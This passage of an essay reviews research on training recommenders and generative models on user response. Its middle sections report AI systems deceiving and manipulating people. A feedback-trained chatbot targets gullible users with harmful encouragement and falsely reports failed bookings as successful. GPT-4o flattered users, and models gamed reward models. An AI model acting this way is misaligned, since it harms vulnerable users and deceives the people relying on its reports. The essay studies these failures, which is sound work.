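In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he values each later one at +100. After three, the total is −300 by his initial preferences, +300 by his final preferences, and +100 if each is scored by the preferences he had when he was shown it.

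The researchers compared eight goals that a designer might choose.

| What the system maximizes | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | It pays to convert Bob if the system plans at least three steps ahead |
| Satisfaction by final preferences | It pays to convert Bob immediately, because his earlier objections don't count |
| Satisfaction by initial preferences | Someone who changes his mind for good reasons can't change the goal |
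| Satisfaction by the preferences people would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on those preferences, and some unwanted influence remains |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no effect on how preferences develop | The system can't teach anyone a new taste, and may have to do nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Clickbait can still pay, and the system can't plan useful long-term help |
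| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer must decide which set is correct, and influence away from it can still pay |
| An outcome that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as having no system | When the versions disagree strongly, the only acceptable action may be to do nothing |

Serving someone's initial preferences can still be a reason to change them. In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that served his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he was.

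The last goal in the table is the most cautious. It would allow a music course if the student approved of it both before and after taking it, but would block it if any version of her thought it made her worse off, even if she later loved it. It can't allow Bob's conversion, because his original self objects.

Someone who dreads a therapy programme and is later glad to have taken part could have the same scores as Bob, so a designer can't tell acceptable influence from manipulation by looking at the scores. The examples are deliberately simple and don't show how often each problem would arise, but one clear case is enough to show that a goal isn't safe in every situation. Carroll and colleagues were still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

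### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A recommender can only choose from existing items, while a language model can write something new for each person. Companies have become interested in training these models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what might happen if they did.

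The researchers started with a chatbot that its makers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and each round of training made the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers that rated well. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour when the simulated users wanted encouragement, and to agree with even their most extreme political views. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

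In a more worrying test, only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't mention that the users were gullible. It gave them harmful encouragement while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. A system would therefore get the most thumbs-ups by giving harmful encouragement only to the susceptible users.

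| Approach | Thumbs-up from ordinary users | Thumbs-up from susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 686 | 6 | 692 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encouraging only with susceptible users | 686 | 18 | 704 |

Targeting raises approval from 69.2% to 70.4%, which the company would see as a small improvement. An average over all users would also hide most of the harm. In the study, standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2% of users.

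Williams and colleagues found no reliable remedy for the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data to the training had little effect on it, even when that data made up three-quarters of the total, although the chatbot's scores on the standard tests improved. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough for the trip.

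In most of these results, the chatbot exploits weaknesses that users already have. The result closest to Russell's argument comes from conversations in which simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to play down the risks and persuade more users to go ahead. The researchers acknowledged that this set-up was unrealistic. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than one or two steps did.

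### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, real users encountered flattery similar to that in these simulations. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

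OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company thought ChatGPT had become sycophantic. OpenAI had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward it used in training. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users can favour agreeable answers.

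The A/B tests before release didn't reveal the problem, because the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is good evidence that user approval can be a misleading target outside a laboratory. But OpenAI changed several things at once and described its findings as an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The episode also isn't evidence that ChatGPT changed its users, because OpenAI trained the model towards answers that people already tended to approve of and withdrew it within days.

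In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but less with flattery they come to depend on, because they might still report being satisfied months later.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that most recommenders, at least until recently, predicted the next click and were not rewarded for changing their users. These systems may well have shown people extreme videos, but seeking immediate clicks is enough to explain that. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had measured how much recommenders harmfully influenced preferences in practice.

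This objection is getting weaker. YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and in 2024 Carroll and his co-authors cited research on using it to improve retention at a very large short-video service. If a system is rewarded when people return next month, anything that brings them back raises its reward, including a change in their tastes.

Tastes are also hard to change. A person sees hundreds of recommendations, talks to friends and uses other services, so any one suggestion probably has a tiny effect on later clicks. Under the formula for Netflix's retention tests, a test would need about 76 million people in each group to detect a rise in the click rate from 5% to 5.01%. Few researchers could run such a test, but the largest platforms have enough users to learn from effects of that size.

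More capable systems could also partly overcome this resistance, because they can learn from longer sequences of choices, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can adapt its arguments to one person. Williams and colleagues expected manipulation to become more effective as long-term training methods improved. But a better algorithm doesn't make people more persuadable, and they can still stop using a service or hear other opinions elsewhere.

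The strongest objection is that researchers partly built the conclusion into the simulations. Krueger and colleagues stated that their users' interests shifted by construction. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarization rule themselves, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing preferences would raise engagement. The experiments show that learning systems can find a way to raise engagement by changing people when one exists, but not that one exists in real life. More capable systems may produce more realistic simulated users, but researchers would still have to check those users against real people.

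Studies of real users often don't test whether a recommendation algorithm changes people's tastes. For example, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest and fills people's feeds accordingly. That error can occur without any change in what people want.

A recommender's influence is also hard to separate from other influences on its users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* attributes many of social media's problems to the combination of algorithms and human behaviour. For example, American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A user whose opinions hardened might therefore be responding to the politicians, to the ranking that rewarded them, or to both.

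A platform could test Russell's claim more directly by adapting the ideal year-long experiment on musical taste. One group would get a recommender that optimizes long-term engagement, and the other would get one that optimizes short-term engagement. If the long-term group's free choices became easier to predict, and its recommender had repeatedly accepted fewer immediate clicks to make them so, that would be strong evidence for his argument.

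## Generative models trained on audience response, 2023 to 2026

Most of the systems described so far choose among finished works. Upworthy's tests could only pick the best of the headlines its editors had written, even if all of them were dull. Companies can also use click records to train a generative model to write new text of the kind that tends to get the most clicks.

Meta published the largest test of this idea in advertising. In November 2023 its advertising software began suggesting several rewrites of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can edit or ignore, and the advertiser can run up to five versions of the ad. The first model behind this feature was trained to imitate a set of rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, trained on clicks.

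### How AdLlama learned from clicks

Many advertisers had already written several texts for the same ad and let Meta try them all. This gave the researchers pairs of ads with the same image, title and targeting settings but different text. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had each appeared at least 2,000 times, which left about 7 million pairs. In each pair, the text with the higher click-through rate counted as the better one.

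They used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any ad text a score, r. The scores of two texts, A and B, imply a probability that A gets the higher click-through rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.28 raises the chance to 57%, and a lead of 1 raises it to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible.

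On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. This is partly because the recorded winner isn't always the better text. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.3% and 3.1%, and each appears 2,000 times, the better one has less than a two-thirds chance of getting more clicks, so even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong about many such pairs.

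The pairs may also be biased in a way that more data would not fix. In ad tests, Meta's platforms can show two texts to different kinds of people even when the targeting settings are identical. The reward model may therefore have learned, in part, which texts Meta's system shows to people who click a lot.

A judge that picks the better ad 57% of the time is of little use for choosing between two finished ads. If their click-through rates are 3.0% and 3.3%, a coin toss yields 3.15% on average and the judge yields 3.17%. Training a generative model on the judge's scores can produce a larger gain, because the model can learn which features tend to raise the score and combine several in one text.

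The researchers then trained the language model by reinforcement learning. The reward for each variation it writes is

score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how much more likely the trained model is to write a text than the model it started from was. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Length is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The constants β and α set the size of the two penalties. In this invented example, β is 0.1 and α is 0.01.

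| Variation | Score | Drift | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 1 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Lively | 1.6 | 3 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Long and repetitive | 2.0 | 9 | 60 | 0.5 |

Without the penalties, training would favour long, repetitive text. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write too much.

Despite the penalties, the text became repetitive or irrelevant after a certain number of training steps, even as its scores kept rising. The model had learned to produce text that the reward model overrated, an example of Goodhart's law. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to decide which version to keep.

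### Ten weeks on Facebook

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an imitation model, both built from the same version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. After adjustments for past performance and other differences, the click-through rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitation model, a relative gain of 6.7%, or about 20 more clicks for every 10,000 times an ad appeared.

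The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.7% to 13%. The unadjusted figures are 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%.

Better writing may not explain all of the increase in click-through rate either. Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 variations each, compared with 16.8 in the other group, though they did not create more ads. Meta's system shows the best-performing variations more often, so having more variations could raise the click-through rate even if the average text were no better. Jiang and colleagues interpret the extra variations as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions more, which is also plausible.

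The experiment also didn't compare AdLlama with human writers, because the control group got suggestions from another language model and everyone could edit the suggestions or write their own.

Jiang and colleagues call the click-through rate a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. With a click-through rate of 3%, an ad that appears 2,000 times gets 60 clicks. If one click in 50 leads to a sale, the ad produces about one sale, which is too few to compare two versions of its text. The researchers describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they measured clicks, not sales, and the additional visitors may have been less likely to buy.

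The AdLlama researchers left creativity and the variety of ads on the platform to later work. The model learned from a fixed set of ads written by people, which limited how far it could reinforce its own patterns. The researchers suggest training future versions on the results of machine-written ads. That could help a model find new styles, but each version would then learn from a market that the previous version had helped to shape, as with film forecasts.

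### A comparison with human writing

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, tested machine-written product titles against titles that people had written for the same products. Most of the researchers work for the Chinese company Alibaba.

The researchers' first attempt failed. An ordinary language model wrote several titles each for a million products, and the researchers tested these against the human titles for two weeks. They then trained a model on 50,000 pairs in which the machine's title had won. The new model's titles beat the human ones in only 42.1% of comparisons.

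Many of the earlier wins were due to luck, since a title shown 100 times may get four clicks while an equally good one gets two. A model trained on products with at most 100 views ranked titles correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for a model trained on products with more than 500 views.

Chen and colleagues therefore gave more weight to large wins and to wins that recurred in a parallel test. They also had the model imitate a varied set of successful titles, because its own suggestions were repetitive. Compared with human-written titles, the final system raised the click-through rate by 1.11% and advertising revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. The difference between this click-through gain and AdLlama's 6.7% doesn't show which method is better, because the platforms and comparison texts were different.

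### Putting quality and variety into the reward

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for search ads at the Chinese company Baidu that includes some of what AdLlama left out. Its reward includes a prediction of whether someone who sees the ad will click and then become a customer. It also includes scores for length and format, for what the researchers call semantic quality (accuracy, relevance and compliance with advertising rules), and for variety. The variety score falls when an ad contains phrases the model uses too often.

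The researchers added these rewards one at a time and compared the results after 150 training steps.

| Rewards used | Predicted conversion (%) | Variety score | Semantic quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128 | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Also conversion | 0.450 | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Also variety | 0.320 | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Also semantic quality | 0.184 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, with some penalties on individual words | 0.203 | 0.965 | 0.939 |

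Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversion but cut the variety score by more than half, because the model reused a few phrases that scored well. Adding the other rewards reversed the loss of variety but cut predicted conversion by more than half.

Part of that loss in conversion may not be real, because the table's conversion figures are a reward model's predictions. The model that scored 0.450 could have been exploiting prediction errors, as AdLlama's training eventually did, and Wang and colleagues reported no live test of it. In a test on real users, the full system raised the rate at which people who saw an ad became customers by 9.19% over Baidu's older production model, while a newer model without these rewards had raised it by 5.25%. A company can therefore include variety in the training target and still make money.

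The variety score also has a weakness, because the researchers measured variety with the same formula they used in training. A model can avoid overused phrases by rewording the same sales pitch, and the formula would score the result as varied. Wang and colleagues list rewards for variety of meaning as future work.

### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether training for approval also makes models less honest. They used Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

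The audience was 20 invented people, all played by another language model, GPT-4o mini. Each read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the models on the messages that most of the audience chose. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's written thoughts.

A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. These are the shares it flagged before and after the training that used the audience's thoughts.

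| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

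The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in Qwen's disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. That is a rise from about 17 posts to 49, which is too large to put down to chance. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 39.6%, but only from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. Llama's false posts fell from about 80 to 57.

The flagged cases were often small inventions. One pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing reported 80 dead when the article had said at least 78. Populist rhetoric is a more debatable entry in the table, because a candidate can attack opponents without saying anything false.

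El and Zou conclude that models behave worse as they become more competitive. Nine of the ten pairs of figures in the table moved in that direction, but false statements can't have produced most of the competitive gain. After training, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with those of the original model, 7.5 percentage points more than an even split. Its false posts increased by only 3.1 points. Even if every additional false post had turned a certain defeat into a certain win, more than half of the gain would have come from something else. For Llama's sales pitches, the gain was 5.9 points and the increase in misrepresentation was 0.3. A company that filtered out the falsehoods might therefore keep most of the gain, although GPT-4o may have missed subtler exaggerations.

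The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with audience members described by age, income and education, without a life story. Populism and misrepresentation again rose on average. Disinformation in the election task did not rise, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

In one test, real people compared product descriptions from the original Llama with those from the trained version and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly what the simulated audience had predicted. This is good evidence that training on simulated shoppers can make descriptions more appealing to people, but not that people prefer false claims, since few of the descriptions contained any.

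Nobody in either audience bought anything. A real customer who receives a plastic case instead of a silicone one can return it, write an angry review and avoid the seller next time. Readers of a false news post may know from another source that it is false. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication. A simulated audience that makes only one choice can't show how strong that penalty is, or whether months of such messages would change what people like. Such an audience may also favour writing that resembles a language model's own style.

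### Two sources of sameness

Generative models may produce similar works even when nobody trains them on clicks. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator to a program that describes images, and used each description as the prompt for the next image. They ran 700 of these loops for 100 rounds each, using 100 varied starting prompts and seven levels of randomness in the descriptions.

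One loop began with a prime minister studying papers about a fragile peace deal, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with an empty, luxurious red room. The final images from all the loops fell into 12 groups, which Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music". The groups include lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night.

The number 12 is only a rough guide. The method will sort any collection of images into groups, and it gave between 14 and 20 when applied to each level of randomness separately. The recurrence of the same scenes from unrelated prompts is more convincing. Other combinations of image and description models also ended in clusters of similar pictures.

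No audience rated these images, and the models learned nothing during the experiment, so optimization for response within the loop can't explain the result. The computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal emphasized this in *‘Visual elevator music’* (2026), arguing that sameness begins before models train on one another's output and that cultural stagnation is "already happening". The experiment supports the first claim much better than the second. People rarely pass a picture through 100 rounds of description without intervening. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed long before AI that stories people retell from memory also drift towards what the tellers find familiar, and Hintze and colleagues had no human chains to compare with theirs.

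In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied a more ordinary use of generative AI. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

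| | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating, compared with writers working alone | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating, compared with writers working alone | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the same group, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

"Usefulness" meant mainly whether the story suited its readers and could become a publishable book. The increases in similarity were roughly a tenth of the range of scores among stories written without AI, which was only 8.1 points. Writers who had done badly on a separate test of creativity gained most from the ideas, while the most creative gained little.

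The AI-assisted stories are therefore slightly better individually, but someone who reads fifty of them gets less variety. Each writer has a reason to accept the help, because the loss of variety appears only across the collection.

How people use a generative model affects the variety and quality of what they write. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write 1,000-word stories, first alone and then with ChatGPT 3.5. They randomly assigned each student to one of three arrangements: ChatGPT supplied the ideas, outline and draft, and the student could only approve or reject them; the student devised the idea and outline, and ChatGPT wrote the draft; or the student worked with ChatGPT at every stage. The stories that ChatGPT led were less varied in genre and meaning than those from the other two groups, and scored lower for quality than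 those of students who worked with it at every stage. Total writing time was about the same in all three groups.

These studies don't completely isolate the models' own tendencies, because GPT-4 and ChatGPT had already been trained on human ratings. If they tend to produce familiar material, that may come partly from what the raters liked.

In Baidu's comparison, the same language model wrote less varied ads once the researchers rewarded predicted conversion. This is the best evidence that optimizing for response reduces variety further than a model's own habits do, though it is only one experiment on search ads. It suggests that the two causes need different remedies. A writer can counter a model's habits by bringing her own idea, but a company that trains on response has to change the reward.

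### AI dramas, video feeds and music

Apps such as ReelShort and DramaBox sell serial dramas in vertical episodes of a minute or two. The first episodes are free, viewers pay to see the rest, and producers find many of their customers through social media ads. With generative video, a producer can advertise a story before filming any of it and use clicks to measure interest, much as Gallup's Want-to-See test used interviews in the 1940s.

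A producer who tests stories with ads alone will tend to choose those with the most clickable premise, even if others would earn more. Suppose she spends $10,000 advertising each of two stories. A tale about a secret billionaire brings in 5,000 viewers who pay an average of $1.60, or $8,000 in total. One about a family bakery brings in 2,500 who pay an average of $4.40, or $11,000. She can't collect payments until the later episodes exist, so an ad test would show only that the billionaire story attracts more viewers.

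In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing them. In both, people wrote the prompts and the software ranked the clips after they were made. A feed that generated each clip to keep a particular viewer watching would combine the methods behind AdLlama with those of a recommender system.

Music has the clearest figures on how much AI work companies receive and how much of it anyone plays. In July 2026, Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reported that AI-generated tracks now made up most uploads to the French streaming service. Deezer was slightly more cautious that October. Its announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), said that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks each day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

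Those tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload large numbers of tracks and use software to play them, which lets them collect a share of the royalties. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. If the 85% rate still applies, plays of AI tracks by real listeners make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. Fraudulent plays can earn royalties without anyone listening, so they don't indicate what an audience values.

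These figures don't show that listeners have rejected AI music. Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so people mostly have to look for them. Its detector may also miss some tracks. Deezer sells that detector to others, so it has a financial interest in the subject.

Listeners don't seem to notice when music is AI-generated. In a 2025 survey for Deezer by the polling company Ipsos, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, only 87.5% would have failed by guessing at random, so people may have assumed that most music is human. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users in the 2026 survey thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October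 already had at least one such track.

The 57% could reflect very little AI music. If each newcomer had 1,000 tracks and the AI tracks were spread at random, fewer than one AI track in 1,000 could produce that figure. The newcomers and the survey respondents are also different people, so the two percentages don't measure how many listeners were wrong.

In the same survey, 54% of people expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic-sounding music to streaming services. This figure does not measure whether music has actually become less varied.

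### Cheaper work for small audiences

Falling costs ought to help people with unusual tastes. In the earlier broadcasting example, an opera with 220 viewers earned $22 from advertising, and a third comedy channel would have earned more. If a programme costs $500 to make, neither the opera nor the comedy covers its cost. At $5, both do, and with no limit on the number of channels, both can be shown.

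Aguiar and Waldfogel's estimates, and the growth of independent labels in the charts, show that digital recording benefited listeners by bringing them music that companies would once have turned down. There is less evidence that generative AI has a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues suggest that tools like AdLlama could help small businesses that can't afford marketing staff, but they did not report separate results for these businesses. Doshi and Hauser found the largest improvements among the least creative writers, so the technology can help people who would otherwise struggle to produce something others enjoy. It is unclear whether their stories would reach readers whom existing fiction neglects.

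Deezer's low listening figures are weak evidence against the idea. Small audiences produce few streams by definition, and a lullaby in a language with few speakers could be precious to the hundred families who play it. Total streams would not show the difference between that lullaby and a track that a hundred people each played once. Repeat plays by real subscribers would be more informative, as would people's willingness to keep AI music available to them. Deezer plans to let users remove it from their search results before the end of 2026. In the Ipsos surveys, 45% of streaming users in 2025 and 41% in 2026 said they would like to filter it out.
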